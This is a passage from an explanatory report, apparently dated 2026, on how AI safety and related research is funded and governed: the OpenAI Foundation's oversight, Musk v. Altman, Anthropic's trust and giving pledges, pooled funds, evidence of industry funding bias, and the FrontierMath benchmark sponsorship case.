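OpenAI met the deadline for a second foundation-only director about seven weeks early. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which is otherwise very critical, accepts that Christiano's appointment on 9 September satisfied the requirement. California requires a "current" director, which leaves some doubt, but Delaware's announcement requires only that two of the foundation's directors stay off the company's board.

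The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025, so Not For Private Gain expected the first annual report around the anniversary. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. The memorandum requires a report "at least annually" but sets no exact date, so the company could claim that it has until the end of the calendar year. That would be a generous reading, since it made the promise in October 2025.

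Even a report delivered on time might not reveal much. The memorandum doesn't specify what the report must contain, and the company, not the foundation, writes it. A description of new products and their benefits could arguably meet the requirement. Not For Private Gain calls for the company to cover eight topics, including what the Safety and Security Committee knew before the Hugging Face breach and how directors handle conflicts between their two boards. The attorneys general could ask for the same information at their regular meetings, but the public would not necessarily hear the answers.

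### What the attorneys general have done since

Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach in September 2026 and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reports that he accuses the company of breaking a state law against unfair or fraudulent business practices by knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He blamed an internal culture that put growth ahead of safety.

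OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls and more isolated test environments. Bonta's office says the company still hasn't answered detailed questions about its security incidents. If so, the regular meetings have not given California all the information it wants.

Bonta is suing in San Francisco Superior Court for money and an order against the practices he considers unlawful, according to Sostav, a Russian trade publication. The memorandum designates the same court for disputes, but neither Sostav nor the Los Angeles Times mentions any claim that OpenAI violated the memorandum or that the foundation's directors failed in their duties.

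Consumer law was probably the easier route, because Bonta can build that case on what the company did, much of which OpenAI has described publicly. He would need evidence of what the foundation's directors knew and decided to win a charity case. His lawyers may find some of that evidence anyway if they ask whether anyone warned the Safety and Security Committee.

Other states have also focused on the company. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June a coalition of 42 attorneys general was already investigating the company's user safety, data practices and child protection. After the breach, 15 states demanded records from OpenAI, citing consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. OpenAI replied that it took their questions seriously and would give them a technical report.

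These actions put pressure on the company to be safer. But no attorney general has publicly used charity law to question how the foundation oversees the company or how quickly the foundation spends its money, and only a few officials have the power to pursue those questions.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk's lawsuit was the largest attempt by a private person to enforce OpenAI's charitable purpose. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated property for a particular charitable purpose. He accused Altman and Brockman of violating that duty by turning OpenAI into a profit-seeking business. Musk dropped his fraud claims shortly before the trial, leaving claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He also accused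 Microsoft of helping with the breach.

Musk wanted the money to go to charity. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay the foundation up to $150 billion, which would have increased its assets by more than two thirds. Because the foundation owns a stake in OpenAI, it would have gained less if OpenAI had paid part of the bill. Musk also asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts (Fortune, 2026).

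The nonprofit was one of the defendants, so it was opposing a claim that could have made it much richer. Its directors may have had good reasons, since Musk owns a competing AI company and they may have thought the claim was baseless. But while a charity can normally sue people who have taken its property, this one is unlikely to sue a company that shares most of its directors. That makes it more important that someone outside the charity can sue.

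Before the trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no right to sue and that there was no charitable trust to enforce. Much of Musk's donations had passed through donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors give up legal ownership of the money but can recommend grants. A Delaware law professor told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't stop a nonprofit from becoming a business.

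Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless ruled that Musk could sue as a donor. She relied partly on a 2005 case in which a court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The university had taken the donor's money but failed to appoint anyone qualified. Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, but it gives a useful argument to donors who attached a clear purpose to their gifts.

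In May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims (Associated Press, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The cut-off dates for his claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The jurors answered only questions about timing, The Decoder (2026) reports, so they never decided whether a trust existed or whether anyone had violated it.

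Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A separate appeal that made news over the summer was filed by his company xAI in a trade secrets dispute. Even if Musk won an appeal on the time limit, it would probably lead to more proceedings in the lower court, not a payment to the foundation.

The verdict doesn't settle whether the October 2025 recapitalization was lawful, and a lawsuit about that deal would not face the same timing problem for some years. OpenAI's other donors gave roughly $100 million in cash, so one of them might sue. That donor would have to show that the gift was for a specific purpose, which could be difficult if they simply wrote a cheque to a research lab.

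The lawsuit did reveal details of what the nonprofit gave up. According to the January ruling, OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed into the for-profit business after 2019. The total cap on investors' profits was "north of $250 billion", which they had to receive before the nonprofit got its share. The cap on Microsoft's 2023 investment of $10 billion was $60 billion, rising by 20% a year from January 2025.

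Given these figures, the critics' case that the nonprofit did not get a fair price is stronger than it looked in 2025, at least for anyone who expects OpenAI to grow very quickly. If all the caps totaled $250 billion at the start of 2025 and rose at Microsoft's rate, and the company became worth $5 trillion within about 14 years, the old profit rights would have been worth more than the foundation's stock and warrant. A higher starting cap would shorten the 14-year period.

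### What would a public offering change?

A public offering would give outsiders far more information about OpenAI, which would have to publish audited accounts, describe its main risks, and disclose significant dealings with companies in which its leaders have a stake. The *OpenAI Report Card* estimates that Altman has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and reports that ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look at such dealings before a listing.

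Shareholders with more than 10% of a listed US company generally have to report their trades within two business days. If the lab were listed, outsiders could therefore learn within days that the foundation had sold shares to pay for grants, instead of waiting for a tax return that can arrive almost two years later.

A stock market listing would also let more people sue. Shareholders in a Delaware public benefit corporation can sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit, but in an unlisted company they need at least 2% of the shares, which is about $17 billion of stock at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. A wealthy critic or a small pension fund could afford that, but the suit would be over the company's conduct, not the foundation's grants.

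US stock exchanges normally protect investors by requiring a majority of independent directors, but they exempt companies in which one holder has more than half of the votes for directors. OpenAI could probably claim this exemption because the foundation appoints the whole board. The restructuring agreements would still require an independent majority, which makes it more important for the attorneys general to enforce them.

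It is also unclear whether a stock market listing would change any of the foundation's powers. An ordinary share sale requires 21 days' notice only if it shifts control of the company or weakens the Class N stock. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the Safety and Security Committee's contract would continue. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the relevant documents with its prospectus, since investors would want to read them anyway.

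Most new shareholders would buy the stock to make money, so their lawsuits would not necessarily help the mission. Some might sue because the committee delayed a profitable model. The charter's mission-only rule would give directors a good defence, but the prospect of years in court could still make them hesitate.

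## How do labs without a nonprofit parent fund such research?

Labs without a nonprofit parent pay for outside research through company grants, gifts from their founders and staff, and funds they share with other donors. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, uses all three. At the offer price of $83 a share, the stock that the company, its founders and its employees had set aside or pledged for good causes was worth almost $250 billion, compared with the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion at the end of 2025. Very little of it has reached a charity yet, and the founders may withdraw their part, which is nearly half of the total.

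### A trust that governs but doesn't give

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust governs the company but, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, does not also give money away. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to go public, describes a special class of shares, Class T, that lets the Trust elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The Trust gained this power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by the company's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a right to elect more directors over time. The Trust's appointees became a majority in 2026, when Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, was joining the board.

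In a dispute, the founders could probably deny the Trust that majority by blocking its candidate for the deciding board seat. The Trust fills three of the board's seven seats by itself, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Other shareholders elect three more directors, but the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes in those elections, so they effectively make the choice. The Trust nominates the last director, who could break a tie, but that person can't join or leave the board without the consent of the board's nominating committee. Head Topics expects the founders to control the committee, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, is on it.

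The Trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Like the OpenAI Foundation, it would have to persuade the directors to do so or replace them.

Trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. A trustee who owned shares would lose money whenever a safety decision lowered the share price, so the rule removes an obvious reason to approve risky decisions. Anthropic pays the trustees only for their time and service. The Class T stock has no economic rights, such as dividends, and the trustees can't sell it.

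This also explains why the Trust has no grant budget. It controls board seats at a company worth about $1.5 trillion but has no claim on that value. If the OpenAI Foundation blocked a model and the company's value fell, the foundation would have less to give away, whereas the Trust would lose no money if it did the same at Anthropic. But the foundation could hire lawyers and inspectors with its own money, while the Trust would presumably have to ask Anthropic for the funds.

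Trustees barred from owning stock can still have other financial interests in the company. Anthropic made the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar a trustee in January 2026 and later hired him as its first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that he went easy on the company as a trustee, but a trustee hoping for such a job would have a reason to. Trustees choose their own successors, in consultation with the company. In early October, loops (2026) noted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the Trust was not public. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether, or how, a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the Trust.

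### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's largest philanthropic fund is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, a limited liability company (LLC) that it wholly owns. Anthropic has contributed 846.8 million of its own shares to the Fund, which made up 5% of the company in June 2026 and were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic explains that it chose an LLC over a 501(c)(3) charity so that it could switch between forms of giving. The Fund might make large donations to nonprofits or directly pay particular groups of people, such as workers displaced by AI. Anthropic promises not to use the Fund's stock for lobbying or political giving.

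This flexibility comes with less public oversight. Unlike a US charity, a company's own LLC normally doesn't have to publish a list of its grants or answer to a state attorney general for how it uses its assets, at least until the money reaches a charity. The Fund also has no authority over Anthropic, because Anthropic owns it.

Anthropic has not set a timetable for payments or announced who will choose the recipients. It has promised more details on the Fund's governance and a public-benefit report on the Fund's progress, according to Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but called it "all so abstract" in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*.

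The Fund may grow quickly if Anthropic does. For every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2% of the shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is the offer price, so the first increase could come at $124.50 a share. The Fund would then hold about 7% of the company instead of 5%, and its value would roughly double to $148 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's warrant works similarly but needs a tenfold rise. However, the foundation already holds its warrant, while Anthropic's board can decide not to add any shares.

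### Founders and employees

The table values each part of Anthropic's giving at the offer price, using the share counts and estimates that Canelakes reports.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | Who chooses the recipients | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | Not announced | Company has contributed the shares; no payment dates |
| Employees' pledges | About $20 billion | Each employee | Depends on employees keeping their pledges |
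| Company's match | About $46 billion | Employees, through the gifts it matches | Company has reserved shares |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Each founder | Revocable at any time |

Together these come to about 17% of the company. Anthropic puts the shares dedicated to public purposes at roughly 20%, so it seems to include the founders' pledges as well.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private share price, and less than a month later the pledges were worth $112 billion. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so a charity would struggle to show in court that it had reasonably relied on one. The founders haven't decided when to give or to whom, and most of their shares are under a lockup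 that may prevent them from selling until November 2027.

They may well keep their word. But Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

The founders could give away their ordinary stock and still control the company, because their 50.1% of the votes comes from a single special share that has no economic value. Charities also don't always get to vote the shares donated to them. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

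The employees' giving is smaller but more likely to happen soon. About half the staff take part in a matching programme. The company donates three shares for every share given by a longer-serving employee and one for every share given by a newer employee. TechCrunch's estimates imply an average match of about 2.3 to 1, so roughly two-thirds of the stock employees have pledged must come from longer-serving staff.

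The match is Anthropic's firmest promise to outside charities. The company has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges employees made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then use donor-advised funds, which have no yearly payout requirement, so a donor can take a tax deduction years before a working charity receives anything.

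This money may matter more for AI safety research than anything the OpenAI Foundation has announced. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of it will go to safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good. If a tenth of the employees' gifts and the match went to AI safety, the field would receive about $6.6 billion, 50 times the $130 million in AI resilience grants that the foundation was finalising in 2026.

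Having many donors lets a researcher who annoys one Anthropic employee apply to another, but this advantage is limited because the employees tend to share ideas about which safety research is promising. They also all have wealth in the same company, so a nonprofit funded mainly by them would lose income if its criticism lowered Anthropic's share price.

### What Anthropic pays for now

Anthropic's biggest research programme with published terms is about economics, not AI safety. In July 2026 it committed $200 million to study how society could prepare for AI's economic effects. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) sets out five subjects:

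- how employers introduce AI, and whether workers have a say in it
- retraining and help with changing jobs
- income support for people who lose work to AI
- ways to give workers a stake in AI's profits
- public investment, including guaranteed jobs

Most grants will be between $5 million and $30 million, so there may be seven to 40 of them. Universities, research institutes and nonprofits with experience of large field experiments can apply, but individuals can't. Anthropic says the previous version of the programme offered $10,000 to $50,000 per project, and that it found it hard to manage many small grants.

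Large grants also suit these research questions, which can be expensive to study. For example, to learn how people live when a basic income covers all their needs, researchers might pay 500 people $20,000 a year for three years. That would cost $30 million before any analysis. A $50,000 grant could not fund such a study, but a shift to large grants excludes young economists and critics without a big institution behind them.

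One encouraging subject on the list is which taxes would best share AI's gains. The options include taxes on computing power and on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and Anthropic would have to pay both. The OpenAI Foundation's economic programme also lists taxes that would cost OpenAI money, but Anthropic has gone further by inviting proposals to compare them. Anthropic also wants grantees to publish findings at agreed milestones before a project ends. However, the agenda does not specify who will pick the winners or guarantee that grantees may publish whatever they find.

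Anthropic has made several other commitments:

| Commitment | Size | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Corps | $150 million | Early-career workers who help nonprofits use AI |
| San Francisco Foundation | $50 million through 2027 | Bay Area nonprofits |
| Public First Action | $40 million in 2026 | Advocacy for AI safeguards |
| Research on wellbeing | $5 million | Independent studies of AI's effects on users |
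| Free access for scientists | 10,000 places | Use of Anthropic's Claude models |

Only the wellbeing studies and the free access are for research. Public First Action is a political group, and Canelakes treats the money given to it as policy spending, not charity. That money pays for campaigning for rules on AI companies, which the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme leaves out. Claude Corps and the free access could also bring Anthropic paying customers later.

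Labs without a nonprofit parent fund little outside research on how to make AI systems safe. Anthropic says it keeps most of its work on safety and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in-house because the results also have commercial value. This makes sense for research that needs unreleased models, but it also means that mostly Anthropic's own employees check its methods.

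### Google

Much of Google's charitable money for outside research comes from Google.org, its philanthropic arm, which has no authority over Google DeepMind. No trust or foundation has a special vote on safety at the lab.

The AI for Math Initiative, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025 and Google.org funds, is the closest match to the other labs' science grants. Hindustan Times' *TIFR joins global 'AI for Math' initiative backed by Google DeepMind* lists five partners, including Imperial College London and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. They receive money and access to DeepMind's systems, such as AlphaProof, which helps with mathematical proofs, and AlphaEvolve, which looks for new algorithms. Google has not disclosed the amount of funding.

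DeepMind openly says it wants a "feedback loop" between basic research and applied AI, in which mathematicians find problems that its systems can solve and the systems improve as a result. Its partners get tools that few universities could build, and DeepMind learns from expert users where those tools fail. This is a fair exchange, but a mathematician who wanted to study whether AI is harming the field would probably be better off with another funder.

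### Pooled funds

In a pooled fund, several donors contribute money and someone else chooses the grants. The main example in AI safety is the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum set up in October 2023 with help from several philanthropists. The Forum is an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund started with a little over $10 million and pays outside researchers to study the risks of the most advanced models, including how to test whether those models could help with biological or cyber attacks.

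The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, managed the fund until the Forum took over in 2025. This weakened one of the fund's main attractions, its independence from donors. Its staff now work for the Forum's member companies, which donate to the fund and whose models grantees may want to criticise. The fund is also small. A single large grant from Anthropic's economics programme could be three times the fund's starting budget.

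The Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics and science, is more independent of the companies. In October 2026 it announced a $15 million programme with Anthropic and OpenAI to help mathematicians deal with AI. Each company committed $5 million, and the remaining $5 million presumably comes from Simons. Anthropic's share includes computing power and access to Claude, according to its statement in NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians*. Its cash contribution is therefore smaller than OpenAI's. Simons manages the money and awards it for workshops, conferences and lectures, partly through an open call.

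The programme exists because AI now produces mathematics faster than people can absorb it. On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts with nearly 400 results, some with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Exame's *OpenAI destina US$ 5 milhões para estudar matemática produzida por IA* (2026) explains that checking a proof is different from understanding its strategy or what else it could be used for. Mathematicians still have to develop that understanding. Divided among those results alone, $15 million comes to less than $40,000 each, enough for perhaps one small workshop.

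OpenAI gains from the programme because it pays experts to explain and build on OpenAI's own work. The timing also helped, because the company was facing criticism from mathematicians. Antena 3's *OpenAI donează 5 milioane de dolari matematicienilor* reports that a mathematicians' association had just accused OpenAI of plagiarism over its Navier–Stokes proof and complained that nobody in the field had asked for the 6 October release. OpenAI denies the plagiarism. The gift came nine days after the release and looks partly like an attempt to repair relations. But Simons awards the money, so it could fund a workshop on how AI companies should credit human mathematicians, and OpenAI could not veto it.

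### Comparing the four routes

| Route | Who decides | Who can stop the money | What the public must be told | How the donor gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling foundation (OpenAI Foundation) | Its board, most of whom also direct the company | The same board; a court, if it misuses assets | Yearly tax return listing larger US grants | Better reputation for the company; possibly a higher value for its own stake |
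| Company grants (Anthropic, Google) | Managers, or people they appoint | The company, except where it has signed an agreement | Only sums large enough to matter to investors | Customers, useful research, influence with governments |
| Personal giving (Anthropic's founders and staff) | Each donor | The donor, until the gift is complete | Stock gifts by directors and top executives; otherwise little | Tax deductions, reputation, support for causes they believe in |
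| Pooled fund (AI Safety Fund, Simons) | The fund's manager | Donors, by not renewing; the manager, for a single grant | Usually the manager's tax return | Shared credit; research that helps the whole industry |

Most of the new money comes from sources with the weakest disclosure rules. Anthropic's $200 million economics programme is about 0.01% of the company's value, so securities law would probably never require the company to list the grants. A donor-advised fund reports the charities it supports but doesn't have to reveal which donor recommended each gift. A safety organisation could therefore receive most of its income from Anthropic's employees through these funds, and the public couldn't tell unless the organisation published its donors.

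The OpenAI Foundation discloses more, but most members of the board that controls its grants also direct the company. An arrangement like the Simons programme avoids this overlap, but donors seem willing to give up control only over small sums. Pooled funds have handled tens of millions of dollars, compared with tens or hundreds of billions for the other routes.

Anthropic has an unusual chance to change this because it hasn't yet announced how it will govern the Public Benefit Fund. If it gave 1% of the Fund's shares to an independent research funder, the gift would be worth about $700 million at the offer price, roughly 70 times what the AI Safety Fund started with.

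## Does money from an interested company change research?

In medicine it does. Studies paid for by drug and device companies favour the sponsor's product more often than other studies do, a tendency known as the funding effect. There is less evidence on AI. Many AI researchers have company ties, and those who do tend to study different topics and use different tools, but the main studies don't measure whether these researchers' results are also more favourable to companies.

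### How money works without fraud

A sponsor can shape what the public knows by choosing which questions researchers study. Coca-Cola, for example, paid for research on exercise and obesity. A review described in the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) found that over 40% of the food-industry research it could analyse was about physical activity. Only about 10% was about eating highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. These studies could all be sound, since exercise does affect health, but someone who read them all would give too much weight to exercise and too little to sugary drinks.

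The choice of grantees can have a similar effect. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that drug companies once funded and promoted only heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Such funding can shift the overall findings even if no researcher changes an honest opinion. Suppose 50 laboratories use a method that detects a certain harm 60% of the time, and another 50 use one that detects it 20% of the time. If each laboratory runs one study, 40% of the studies find the harm. If a sponsor pays the second group to run four studies each, the figure falls to 28%.

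A sponsor can also influence results through study design. A 2006 overview found that most industry-funded drug trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. These comparisons can't show that a competitor's drug is better.

The threshold for a "significant" result matters too. When Meta studied whether Facebook improved people's wellbeing, it accepted results that chance alone would produce up to 10% of the time. A later study by Meta and academics found that leaving the platform cut votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. That result easily met the threshold Meta used in the wellbeing study, but it was no longer significant after a stricter correction for testing many outcomes. The correction is good practice, but Meta's researchers applied a tougher standard to possible harms than to benefits.

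Companies can also control access to data. Academics who joined a data-sharing project with Meta waited almost two years for the data. After they had published several papers, they learned that the data left out nearly half the users whose political preferences were known. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but the academics had no other data to check it against.

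Companies sometimes withhold research results. Exxon's scientists made accurate forecasts of global warming in the late 1970s, and the company kept them to itself. More recently, four Meta employees told the US Congress that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions were to protect minors' privacy.

Self-censorship is harder to document than suppression because it leaves no evidence such as a deleted file. A researcher who depends on a platform's official data may decide not to publish a study based on data collected without the platform's help. The complaints by former OpenAI economists could involve self-censorship as well as suppression. Scientists rarely discuss such decisions, and *The 'snowball effect'*, which examines early-career funding from the alcohol industry, notes that there is little research on how scientists decide whether to seek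 a company's money.

Finally, a grantee may need the money again next year. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a conference it had regularly supported at the University of Toronto's law faculty after law students there helped to bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Other faculties could learn from this that they might lose funding if they upset a sponsor, even if no sponsor threatens them.

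### The evidence from medicine

The best measurements are in Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Together, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The table gives the main results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1.27 means an outcome was 27% more common among sponsored studies. For example, if 50 of every 100 unsponsored studies had that outcome, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

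| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable result on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 13 | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 |

The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support any claim.

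Sponsored studies were no worse than others on the standard checks for bias. They did about as well at randomly assigning patients to groups, following them up and reporting all the outcomes, and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers therefore concluded that sponsorship causes a bias the standard checks miss. For example, a perfectly blinded trial can still test a new drug against a weak alternative.

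The papers in the review were observational, so something other than sponsors' influence could explain part of the gap. Companies may mainly fund trials of drugs that already look promising. That would explain the better results, but not why sponsored studies' conclusions matched their own results less often, since a conclusion should fit the data however good the drug is.

Newer evidence shows a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. This comparison includes no trials without industry money, so it can't replace the Cochrane figures.

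Researchers have also studied how sponsors affect the choice of topics. The University of Sydney describes a review of 36 articles, covering industries from tobacco to mining. In 19 of them, companies tended to favour research on things they could sell. Food companies, for example, paid for studies of single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, more than for studies of whole diets. Seven more articles drew on companies' internal documents, which are better evidence of intent. These articles describe firms setting research agendas that would support their policy positions and protect them from lawsuits.

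### Ties between companies and AI researchers

The early evidence on AI is mostly about how many researchers have taken companies' money. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up computer science professors at Berkeley, MIT, Stanford and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 52% had received grants or awards from large technology companies, a category that included OpenAI. Among the 33 who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 58%. Counting student fellowships and past jobs, including internships, raised that figure to 97%.

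These numbers cover four elite universities and leave out the many professors who didn't list their funding. They also don't show whether the money changed anyone's work. Abdalla and Abdalla compare technology companies to the tobacco industry but acknowledge the analogy is imperfect, partly because most people think technology has done more good than harm.

Later studies covered far more papers. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked authors' employers on 58,687 papers about language processing. Almost 28% had at least one author from a company, and by 2024 the share was over a third. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted funding acknowledgements in papers from ten AI conferences. The industry-funded share rose from 4% of papers in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.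 These figures are probably too low, since authors don't always acknowledge their funders, and the database lacked NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

Industry-funded papers also get more attention. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of them were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. This may be because companies choose strong researchers or give them more computing power. Citation counts can't show whether the difference comes from these advantages or from undue influence, and a highly cited paper may be entirely correct.

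*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring influence. The researchers looked for recent ties (funding, jobs or collaboration) between 295 papers in leading journals and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. About half of the papers had such a tie, but a reader could have discovered one from only a fifth of them. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie that the journals' rules required the authors to disclose.

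Company ties were also unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This resembles Coca-Cola's interest in exercise, since both direct attention from the product to the customer. However, the study can't show whether the companies changed what scientists worked on or supported scientists who already had those interests. It is also about social media, not AI, although three of the four companies build AI models.

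*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 AI safety papers from five AI companies and six US universities. The companies increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of their safety papers dealt with high-stakes problems in actual use, such as persuasion, medical advice or invented facts.

But the universities' figure was just 6%, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. Outside researchers can't easily study how people use a chatbot when only the company has the records. The study also includes only published papers, so a company that investigated persuasion and kept the results private would look the same as one that never investigated it.

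Sponsors can also influence which tools scientists use. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed 104,226 papers from 2018 to 2025 that cited large AI models. Papers whose authors had received cloud or software credits from companies were less likely to use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, probably because credits pay for the company's own services. Papers whose authors had received hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to use open-weight models. Work done on a closed model is harder for others to repeat, especially if the company later changes or withdraws the model.

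Cause and effect are uncertain here too, because a scientist who already wants to use a closed model has more reason to apply for credits. Trišović and Sivaloganathan describe their results as associations, and they couldn't identify any funding for nearly half of the papers.

An AI version of the Cochrane review would compare the findings of sponsored and unsponsored studies of the same product. AI coding assistants would be a good place to start, because there are already many studies of whether they make programmers faster. GitHub, which sells the Copilot assistant, paid for some of the best-known ones. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) calls those studies rigorous but relies on independently funded work where it can. That caution is sensible, but it doesn't show how much sponsored and unsponsored findings differ.

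### The FrontierMath case

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built it with money from OpenAI, the company. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI could see every problem and all the solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was holding back.

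The public learned this in stages. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, it did not name OpenAI as the sponsor because its contract required OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI had asked for permission before the announcement, but OpenAI did not grant it until the lead-up to the launch of its o3 model, which set a record on the test. Epoch AI then disclosed the funding, but not yet that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

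Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems didn't know who was paying. The forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* suggests that even some people credited as authors on the benchmark's paper didn't know. Epoch AI says its contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted that the organisation "should have pushed harder" for openness, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

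OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Under this agreement, it could still test several versions of a model on them and release the one with the best score, which can inflate the result without any training on the answers. The forum post repeats a second-hand claim that OpenAI used the problems for validation, which is weak evidence.

The 50 held-back solutions allow a partial check, because a model that does much worse on those problems than on the others may have had unfair help. But with only 50 problems, a model that can solve a quarter of such problems could easily score anywhere from 13% to 37% by luck alone. The check would catch a large advantage but could miss one of several percentage points.

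The arrangement damaged trust. Readers thought the test was independent, but one competitor owned it, and mathematicians couldn't decide whether to help OpenAI because they didn't know they were doing so. But the arrangement doesn't show that o3's score was inflated or that Epoch AI wrote problems to suit OpenAI, and Epoch AI was free to test any company's models and publish the results. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they start work.

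### The case for taking the money

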